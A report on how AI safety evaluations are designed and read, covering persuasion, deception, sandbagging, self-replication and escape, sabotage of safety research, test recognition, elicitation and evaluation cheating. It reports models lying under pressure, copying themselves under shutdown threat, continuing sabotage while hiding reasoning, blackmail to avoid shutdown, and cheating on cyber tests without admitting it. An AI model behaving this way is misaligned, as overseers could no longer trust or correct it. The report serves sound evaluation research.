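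A study can also test only one or two routes to a harmful outcome, so a model that gives volunteers no help on those routes might still help on others. Readers need to know which routes were tested, but publishing the details could help an attacker, so AISI withholds them for its high-risk tasks. Omitting how long participants had is harder to defend, and one expert complained that developers' reports often leave out whether it was a day or a week.

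### AISI's persuasion experiments

Persuasion is much easier to study in people, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can measure an opinion without causing a disaster. AISI's study, published in *Science* in December 2025, had 76,977 participants, about 700 times as many as the median uplift study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues.

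British adults rated their agreement with a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

Across the conditions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. Many small shifts or a few large ones could produce that average, so it does not show how many people changed sides. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more so. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift, so a 10-point change would have shrunk to about 4.

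The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes AI persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
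| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed mainly in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. Yet the gap in persuasive power between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. A laboratory that judged a model's persuasive power by its size would therefore often be wrong.

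It could also miss dangerous small models. The researchers raised the effect of an eight-billion-parameter open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 by choosing the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could use a model of that size without going through a company's safeguards.

Tailoring messages to each person, which many people fear most, added very little persuasion. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

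An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of the 466,769 claims accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that a system combining every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who started out opposed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

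The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that tries to produce many facts may simply make more mistakes. If so, a developer might be able to make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. That would help an honest campaigner but do little to protect voters from a dishonest one.

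The results probably overstate what would happen in an ordinary election. Participants were paid and had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, though most stayed longer. Voters with no such incentive may leave the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will often choose to have long political discussions with an AI.

Because the control group had no persuasive conversation, the study also measured the model's total effect, not its uplift over a human campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides that comparison by testing AI against ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than even the experts. Its practical advantage is probably larger than a contest between single persuaders suggests, because a campaign could not hire world champions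 to talk to a million voters at once.

### Models that persuade other models

In its 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab counted a significant change of opinion, in a person or another model, as successful persuasion. Most of the models it tested reached the yellow zone. For the February 2026 update, it tested how well ten newer models could persuade other models, and found that recent reasoning models were much better at this than earlier generations.

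The update also introduces a training method that reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36 per cent without harming general abilities. Shanghai AI Lab presents the method as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities", so it seems to make the listening model harder to persuade. That would be useful for an AI agent that receives messages from strangers' agents, but it would not make the persuading model less effective on people.

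A model is a doubtful substitute for a voter in other ways. It has no job, neighbours or party loyalty to make it resist an argument, and it cannot get bored and leave. It may also agree because its training rewarded agreeable answers. A high score could mean the persuader is skilful or the listener is easily persuaded. Using the same listener for every test makes the comparison fairer, but the model that persuades it most might not be the most persuasive with people.

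### When a stand-in is good enough

AISI's own persuasion work includes a more convincing stand-in for human participants. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best reply at each turn. When they tested its choices on new participants, the choices clearly made open-weight models more persuasive but helped the leading commercial models much less. A model trained on human data can therefore predict human reactions to some extent, but its predictions may be least useful for the models that laboratories most want to test.

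Supporters of automated tests can fairly reply that a human study may finish after the release it was meant to inform. AISI often has only a few weeks with a new model, and it cannot simply repeat a study of volunteers when the developer changes something. Such studies also cost too much to run on every model. An automated test can cover 18 models and show which need closer attention.

Such tests are most useful when models fail them. A model that cannot find obvious mistakes in a protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through one, so a laboratory can reasonably save its volunteers for studies of another model. Leading models stopped failing these tests in 2024 and 2025. Harder questions would restore the differences between their scores, but a higher score would still not show how much of a model's help a novice can use. For biology and chemistry, the case for human studies is therefore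 stronger now than when the tests were new, even though the studies are slow.

Small human studies can mislead officials, who may read "no significant uplift" as "no uplift". In the worked example, the interval includes zero, but the best estimate is that the model nearly doubles the success rate. A laboratory with only 100 volunteers should report the largest uplift it cannot rule out, which is 32 points in this example.

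Leaving people out is harder to justify in persuasion tests, since thousands of them can take part online for a few minutes each. Model-to-model tests could still be useful for screening if their rankings match those from human studies. AISI has published its code and replication materials, so Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the same models on the same issues with AI listeners and see whether the same models are the most persuasive.

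## Testing for deception, self-replication and unsafe self-modification

A model could deceive its operators, copy itself to other computers or rewrite its own instructions without a malicious user. The danger then depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, so laboratories need both propensity and capability evaluations. However, a model may behave better than it otherwise would if it detects that it is being tested.

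Shanghai AI Laboratory has mostly used short automated tests on a wide range of models. AISI has built more elaborate simulations, often to test Anthropic's Claude models.

### Lying and underperforming on request

To test honesty, Shanghai AI Lab used a public benchmark called MASK, which separates lies from mistakes. The tester first asks the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressures it to give a false answer. A model counts as dishonest if, for example, it first says that a drug has side effects but denies it when playing the manufacturer's spokesman. If the model had wrongly believed that the drug was harmless, its denial would be a mistake.

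In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report, about 83 per cent of the models, which would be 15 of the 18, lied under pressure. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more honest. The lab placed most models in its green zone for deception and several reasoning models in the yellow zone. The test measures how easily a person can get a model to lie, which is much less worrying than a model deceiving people for reasons of its own would be, so these ratings are less lenient than they look.

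The laboratory's test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has a similar limit. Testers gave each model a broad multiple-choice exam, then told it to aim for a particular lower score and measured how far its results fell. Models that followed instructions better were also better at this. The result is useful because a model without this skill could not convincingly hide its abilities. But because the testers told the models to underperform, the test does not show whether they would choose to. To measure that tendency, testers would have to give a model a reason to do badly, such as a memo saying that high scorers will lose their internet access, and let it decide.

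### Dishonesty from flawed training data

In February 2026 Shanghai AI Lab examined whether training can make a model dishonest without anyone asking it to lie. It retrained four open-weight models on clean general instructions mixed with medical answers that contained errors. The flawed answers made up 1 to 50 per cent of the mixture, and a control group was trained without them. The laboratory then gave the models part of the MASK test.

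When only 1 per cent of the answers in the training data were flawed, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Reducing the share of flawed answers from 50 to 1 per cent helped only modestly. In related experiments, subtle errors were sometimes as harmful as severe ones. Models also became less honest when they learned from conversations that simulated biased users had rated highly.

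These results matter to any company that retrains a model on its own records, since few records are 99 per cent accurate. However, the laboratory measured the increases against the original models, not the control group. Retraining on clean data might also make a model somewhat less honest, so the flawed answers may not have caused the whole increase.

### Agents that change as they work

Some AI agents save records of past jobs and reuse them. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether this makes them less safe, using 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a list of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. For instance, if customers had responded well to refunds, the agent might start offering unauthorised ones. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each response was safe.

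Ten of the 11 models became less safe. In customer service, these ten gave unsafe responses in at most 10 per cent of cases without the memories and in 90 or 100 per cent with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field. Every score is a multiple of 10 per cent, so there were probably ten cases per field. With so few cases, ten unsafe responses out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 74 per cent. The change in customer service is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models mean little.

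The laboratory also tested agents that collect tools. In 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for one job and later faced a similar but more sensitive job. Agents reused a tool unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. In another 371 cases, the agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software and found a project containing malicious code. The models went ahead with it in 82 to 95 per cent of these cases.

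Adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate with downloaded code from 86 to 3 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 95 to 3, but Kimi K2 barely improved. Reminders also helped unevenly in the tests involving memories. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that they give only superficial protection, which is fair for memories but too sweeping for downloaded code. Claude and Gemini could apparently avoid malicious code but usually didn't unless reminded, which looks more like carelessness than a wish to do harm. The scores don't show whether the reminder made the models reject harmless projects.

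To test agents in a less artificial setting, the laboratory sent them to Moltbook, a social site where AI agents post and comment. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model operate a computer and edit the file containing its own core instructions. Over 48 hours, some models rewrote this file often and others hardly at all. Agents that started with strict safety instructions tended not to change them.

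The laboratory then gave four models the file that one of them, MiniMax-M2.1, had rewritten, and tried 30 attacks on each. The attacks were web pages with hidden or misleading instructions, such as an order to hand over a password. Successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120. The drop could be chance, but it gives no sign that Moltbook made the agents easier to attack. The content of the site may explain why, since 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety. Agents on a forum full of fraudsters might learn something different, and the test used only one rewritten file.

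### One scenario, three possible measurements

In Shanghai AI Lab's newest self-replication test, an agent manages an online service that runs as several identical instances on a cluster of computers. An automated process keeps removing the instances. Adding more to the existing group helps only briefly, because the process removes those too. The agent can escape only by setting up a separate group that the process does not touch.

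Under the prompt, the agent's main job is to keep the service available, and it "must take appropriate measures" if instances disappear. The prompt does not include an instruction to self-copy, but copying is the only way to keep the service available for long. A successful copy therefore shows that the agent can carry out an instruction, but is little evidence of whether it would copy itself unasked. Small changes to the scenario would make it a different test.

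| What is measured | Prompt | Tools | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Create a separate copy of this service | Permission to create new groups | Working copies |
| Instruction-following (the laboratory's version) | Keep the service available | The same | Working copies outside the original group |
| Tendency | Report the number of instances each hour, and create none | The same | Copies that nobody asked for |

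An agent's tools and permissions affect the test result as much as the prompt does. An agent without permission to create a new group will score zero, however much it tends to copy itself. If it instead found and used an administrator's password, that would be strong evidence of a dangerous tendency, even with the laboratory's prompt.

The same behaviour can produce different results under different scoring rules. Mistral Small 3.1 started new instances in every attempt but never set up a separate group, so it scores 100 per cent for replication and zero for escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest escape rate, at 70 per cent, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50 per cent. Most of the 21 model variants never escaped. Because the prompt is in effect a request to escape, a low escape rate may just as easily reflect less competence as greater safety.

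A third score, for creating more than three instances, comes closer to measuring a tendency because the prompt did not ask for so many. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 80 per cent of attempts. But judging by the records, confusion can also lead a model to create extra instances. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a successful copy, found that the original group was still shrinking, and apparently treated the job as unfinished and made another. The laboratory's 2025 experiments are better evidence of a tendency, because the threat of shutdown sometimes led models to make copies even though this was prohibited.

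Another limit is that the agent can copy only the software that sends questions to Claude. Claude's weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls, so every copy, including a new instance in Shanghai, would stop working if Anthropic closed the account. The test is also out of date because it used models from 2025 and earlier, although the laboratory published it in February 2026.

*RepliBench*, a UK AISI test from April 2025, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, including by theft; running them on new computers; getting money or computing power; and keeping the copies running without humans regaining control. Its 20 families of tasks include opening a cloud-computing account and passing an identity check with a forged document. AISI's announcement gives totals of 65 tasks and seven models, while the paper's abstract gives 86 tasks and five models.

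In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, this fell to nine families. The threshold is low, since a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts would meet it. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check and struggled to set up copies that would last.

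UK AISI tested each step of self-replication separately, so its results are stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. A failed test doesn't always show inability, because some models noticed the simulation and refused to continue. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI was reporting fast increases in replication abilities by December 2025, so the April scores can't be used to judge current models.

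### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use models to help with safety research. A model that secretly did this work badly could make later models less safe. UK AISI explained in November 2025 that a model might underperform in this way if it had learned to preserve its own abilities or those of its successors.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A typical task was to write training data that would make a model less inclined to resist being replaced. AISI varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the model was working on its own replacement, and whether a human was involved.

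A second model played the human user and made up the results of the assistant's commands. It could also rewind the conversation and try again if the assistant refused or suspected a test, so the measured rate of suspicion depends on how testers score the different versions. For an assistant that mentions a test in the first two of three versions, the rate is zero if testers count only the last version, 67 per cent if they average all three, and 100 per cent if they count any mention. AISI recorded all three measures.

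An automated judge flagged some conversations as sabotage, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the work openly, sometimes because they treated a model's self-preservation goals as legitimate. Open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage because the researcher knows about it. But it also gave those models fewer chances to commit sabotage, so the absence of sabotage is a little less reassuring.

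*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published by UK AISI in April 2026, expanded the tests to 297 scenarios. Refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI also added a continuation test, which puts a model in the middle of a job that another model has begun to sabotage. The tested model can report the problem, correct it or carry on.

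| Model | Sabotage it began itself | Sabotage it continued | Continued cases in which its output hid its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% | – |

The last column covers only cases in which the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview hid its reasoning so much more often. One possibility is that a more capable model is better at staying in the role it inherited. That would still be a problem in a company where several models share a job, because one model's bad behavior could spread to the others.

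The "none found" column also calls for some caution. If AISI had run each scenario once, zero cases in 297 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1 per cent. A company that gave such a model 10,000 research tasks could then see up to 100 acts of sabotage.

### Models that recognise a test

Models' ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem than the number of scenarios, because a model that recognises a test might behave well in all of them. In the November tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Opus 4.5 did so in 17 per cent. Souly and colleagues found no such mentions from GPT-5, but they could not see its reasoning. The lower figure for Opus 4.5 does not necessarily mean that it suspected a test less often, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

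AISI therefore also asked models directly to tell simulated records from real ones. It took records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had its simulator imitate the same tasks. When shown a real record and a simulated one, the models did little better than guessing. The best, Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62 per cent of the time. But the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, often by noting how sensitive the situation was.

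More realistic software will not solve that problem. AISI argues that a model would be just as suspicious of an equally sensitive real task, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. That holds if companies give models such tasks in practice and the real ones look similar, unless a model can find some other clue that it is being tested. According to AISI, an OpenClaw agent in an isolated AISI test environment identified the institute by name in April 2026.

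In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models respond differently to harmful requests when they think they are being monitored. It presented one setting as a monitored evaluation and the other as unmonitored use. Most models behaved similarly in both, but some advanced reasoning models behaved moderately worse in the unmonitored setting. The comparison may understate the difference if the models did not believe what the laboratory told them.

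All four Claude models in AISI's April tests could reliably identify the test scenarios when asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that test results are therefore a weaker basis for policy than many frameworks assume. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

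### Do staged scenarios invite the behaviour they find?

A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is, but critics think staged scenarios often make models look more dangerous than they are. In the best-known examples, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds cases of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. UK AISI acknowledges two criticisms of such work. The first is that researchers find the behaviour by searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use. The second is that a model that deletes an important file may have misunderstood conflicting instructions.

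Searching through scenarios can also produce false explanations. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and runs each version 20 times. The model's true rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent in every version. There is still a nearly 80 per cent chance that the model will misbehave in at least three of the 20 runs of some version, a rate of 15 per cent or more. If the tester picks that version, removes the threat of replacement and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5 per cent. The threat would then appear to have tripled the rate of misbehaviour, although it had no effect.

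Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to avoid this mistake at AISI. They varied 12 features across 11 settings and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. When they adjusted the settings to produce more misbehaviour, they tried each change on random combinations of features and random models, instead of on the combination they most expected to cause trouble. They then estimated the effect of each feature with the formula

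odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b is the starting level for a given model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds would raise a rate of 1 per cent to about 2, or a rate of 33 per cent to 50.

Giving the model a goal of its own, or goals that conflicted with those of the humans, had some of the largest effects on misbehaviour. In 92 per cent of the cases where either feature made a clear difference, it increased misbehaviour, so the effect is unlikely to have come from one oddly written scenario. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is only modest evidence against the idea that the models were carefully planning towards an outcome, because the scenarios often gave only subtle clues about whether an action would work.

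Varying the settings better addresses the criticism that these tests produce false explanations than the criticism that they are artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues still had to adjust their scenarios until models misbehaved, because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour. Their results are therefore better evidence of what makes misbehaviour more likely than of how often it happens in normal use. However, misbehaviour does happen outside fictional scenarios. In 2026, agents in an AISI cyber test acted against real people, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

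The criticism is also weaker when a test finds nothing. In November 2025, AISI told the model running the scenarios to get the assistant to sabotage its work. That model sometimes went too far, for example by turning a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework for them. This would have cast doubt on any sabotage AISI found. Since AISI found none, the extra pressure makes the result somewhat more reassuring, although the assistant may have recognised that it was being tested.

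Evaluators can check whether apparent misbehaviour has an innocent explanation by reading the full record. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' settings, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the assistant's goals conflicted with the user's, recent Claude models often failed to send the email, which counted as misbehaviour. The records showed that they had often asked the user for clarification first, which is reasonable in a tense situation. Such checks depend on how much of the record evaluators can read. In the November 2025 tests, AISI could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, so it had less evidence for clearing GPT-5.

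## Eliciting full ability and analysing the scores

A capable model can fail a test because of a confusing prompt, a broken tool or too small a computing budget. If a laboratory mistakes such a failure for a lack of ability, it may tell a government that the model is harmless, and a more patient attacker may later get the model to do what it failed to do in the test.

Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, the effort to make a model show its full ability. But a score can also be too high if the model cheats or the tester tunes the test too closely to that model.

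### Prompts and tools

Testers begin by deciding what to tell the model and what to let it use. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, lists the usual techniques. Testers can prompt the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, or pick the best of several answers. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that leads the model through repeated steps, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a test that omits them may greatly understate the model's ability.

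The protocol is a checklist for experiments that test whether an elicitation technique works. Researchers choose a baseline, such as the model with a plain prompt, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. The pilot should reveal faults that would lower the model's score, such as a tool that cuts off every program after ten seconds. Researchers also report the techniques that failed, so that colleagues do not waste time on them. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) now covers elicitation experiments too.

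Tuning can inflate a score if testers use the same tasks to choose a prompt and to measure the model. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 equally hard tasks, and the model's true success rate is 30 per cent with every prompt. By chance alone, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 42 per cent on average. The AI Security Institute therefore keeps separate sets of tasks for development and testing.

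The right amount of elicitation effort depends on the threat scenario. To represent an inexperienced attacker, AISI may take prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. Using an expert's scaffold would overstate what such a person could do alone.

### Attempts and feedback

If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. A laboratory could truthfully report either figure, so readers need to know how many attempts it allowed.

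In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), six models could submit up to 999 answers within a single run. Scores rose on all five benchmarks, including by 6 points on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam (questions for specialists). On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not.

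Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. It is less realistic for a novice in a biology laboratory, who may not discover a mistake for days. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model received no feedback. This scoring measures what the model can produce, but a user with a dozen different answers may not know which to trust.

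Testers can also divide the same computing budget among several shorter runs. Ten short runs beat one long run by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 on FrontierMath, where a model needs time to develop an idea. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the testers split the budget.

### How much computing to allow

Test-time compute is the computation a model can use on a test task. Testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens. For a long time, this had little effect on scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in the Network's 2025 joint test, one model hit the token limit in about 81 per cent of its failures on CyBench, but a much higher limit barely improved its success rate.

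Models released since November 2025 make better use of large token budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported runs of up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

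AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a little over 5 percentage points per doubling of the budget. At that rate, gaining another 10 points would take about 180 million tokens. If a framework set its warning line at 20 per cent, the model would fall below it when tested with 2 million tokens and above it with 50 million.

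Small token budgets particularly affect estimates of time horizons, because they cut off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the task would take a person, from thousands for one minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80 per cent horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is rough, since the set has only a few tasks that long.

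The larger budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from it. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. The low-budget trend better describes what a casual user can do, while the high-budget trend better describes what a well-funded group can do.

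More computing does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the computing budgets typical of published tests with scores at much larger budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
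| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so the gain is between one and two extra problems solved. The software gains are small partly because the usual token budgets are already generous. AISI's blog reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks, but the baseline there is 1 million tokens.

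METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a plain score is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure must take spending into account. AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether they are still solving new tasks when each budget runs out, in which case the score is only a minimum estimate of their ability.

Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of three spending levels. At $2 per attempt, 2 succeed, so each success costs $100. At $10, 25 succeed and the cost per success falls to $40. At $50, 30 succeed and it rises to about $167. The $50 test comes closest to showing the model's full ability, but a criminal who wants to make money would probably spend $10 per attempt.

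AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. The expense comes from repeating them across many tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens could distinguish one generation of models from the next, whereas the full evaluation had 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens. But the short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a model would solve with more computing, which is what a safety tester most needs to know.

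### When to stop

In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that determines when an evaluation has enough runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool keeps updating a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops repeating a task or a whole group of tasks, without interrupting a run in progress, when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation continues to its planned end.

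Early stopping is most dangerous when success is rare, because a short test can easily miss the ability. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tested the tool on an evaluation with 200 questions, each repeated ten times. The tool cut 57 to 97 per cent of the 2,000 planned trials, and AISI reports that the scores were unaffected. The tests used public benchmarks of questions and writing tasks, for which ten repeats is generous. A laboratory that can run a long cyberattack only three times has fewer runs to cut, though skipping each one saves more.

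### Scoring and reading the records

A program can easily check whether a model has found hidden text. For open-ended answers, laboratories often use another model to grade. UK AISI notes that these graders tend to favour long answers and answers from models of their own family. It has developed a statistical method that estimates these biases together with the tested models' performance. Testers still need some human marks, however, to know what a good answer is.

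Grading final answers, even perfectly, does not show how the model reached them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In the hacking tasks, the model is supposed to break into a particular system, so doing that is not cheating. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking other systems, or probing the test software for the answer.

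AISI found that models tried to cheat, without being prompted to, in all the cyber capability evaluations it examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6 per cent), GPT-5.5 (11.4 per cent), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1 per cent) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8 per cent). More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

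AISI had another model read the full record of each run to find the attempts. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases people had already identified. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts, though any remaining false alarms would make the rates too high.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took that action anyway.

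How cheating distorts a score depends on how testers count it. Imagine that a model solves the task honestly in 30 of 100 runs, cheats to get the answer in 14 and fails in 56. If testers don't notice the cheating, its score is 44 per cent. If they count the cheating runs as failures, the score is 30 per cent, which may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If they discard those runs, the score is 30 out of 86, or 35 per cent. That is too high if the model cheats mainly on the hardest tasks, because discarding the runs makes the test easier.

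AISI reads the records by hand before publishing capability results, which takes time. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking only a small sample can miss rare cheating. If a model cheats in 1 per cent of runs, someone who reads 20 records has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none.

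In December 2025, the American centre, CAISI, found the same problem in its old records. On the 40 CyBench tasks, it identified three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 did, but none among the other models it checked. Testers can prevent this by cutting off internet access, but real attackers have it, so the test may then understate what a model can do. Private tasks with no published solutions are a better remedy, though they take more work to write.

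### Error bars

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and no one has cheated. The usual way to express the uncertainty treats each question as a separate random draw:

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.049

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points, either side of 60 per cent, from about 50 to 70.

Now suppose the questions come in ten groups of ten, each about a different computer program. A model that understands a program will probably answer most of the questions about it, so the answers within a group are not independent. Say the groups' scores out of ten are 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The total is still 60, but the tester really has ten pieces of evidence. The standard deviation of the group scores is 3.06, so

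standard error = 3.06/√10 ≈ 0.97 out of 10, or 9.7 points

With only ten groups, the correct multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 38 to 82 per cent. The tester can no longer say with confidence that the model would answer more than half of such questions correctly. The 100 questions estimate the model's score about as precisely as 26 independent questions would. If every group had scored close to six, grouping would not have widened the interval.

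### Accuracy on which questions?

NIST has published two documents on these problems. The draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, sets out practices for three stages of automated benchmarking: choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is for the technical staff who run evaluations, but NIST hopes it will also help people who read the results, such as officials buying software. In its comments on the draft, Princeton University used evidence from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models to argue that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy.

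The second document, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), followed in February. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A score of 60 has a different uncertainty interval for each.

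To see why, suppose the model always answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, always fails 30, and has an even chance on the other 20. If the tester repeats the test, only those 20 can change the score. The standard error is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.2 questions.

| What the reader wants to know | 95% interval for a score of 60 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, on these 100 questions | 56 to 64 |
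| Generalised accuracy, if the questions are independent | 50 to 70 |
| Generalised accuracy, if they come in the ten groups above | 38 to 82 |

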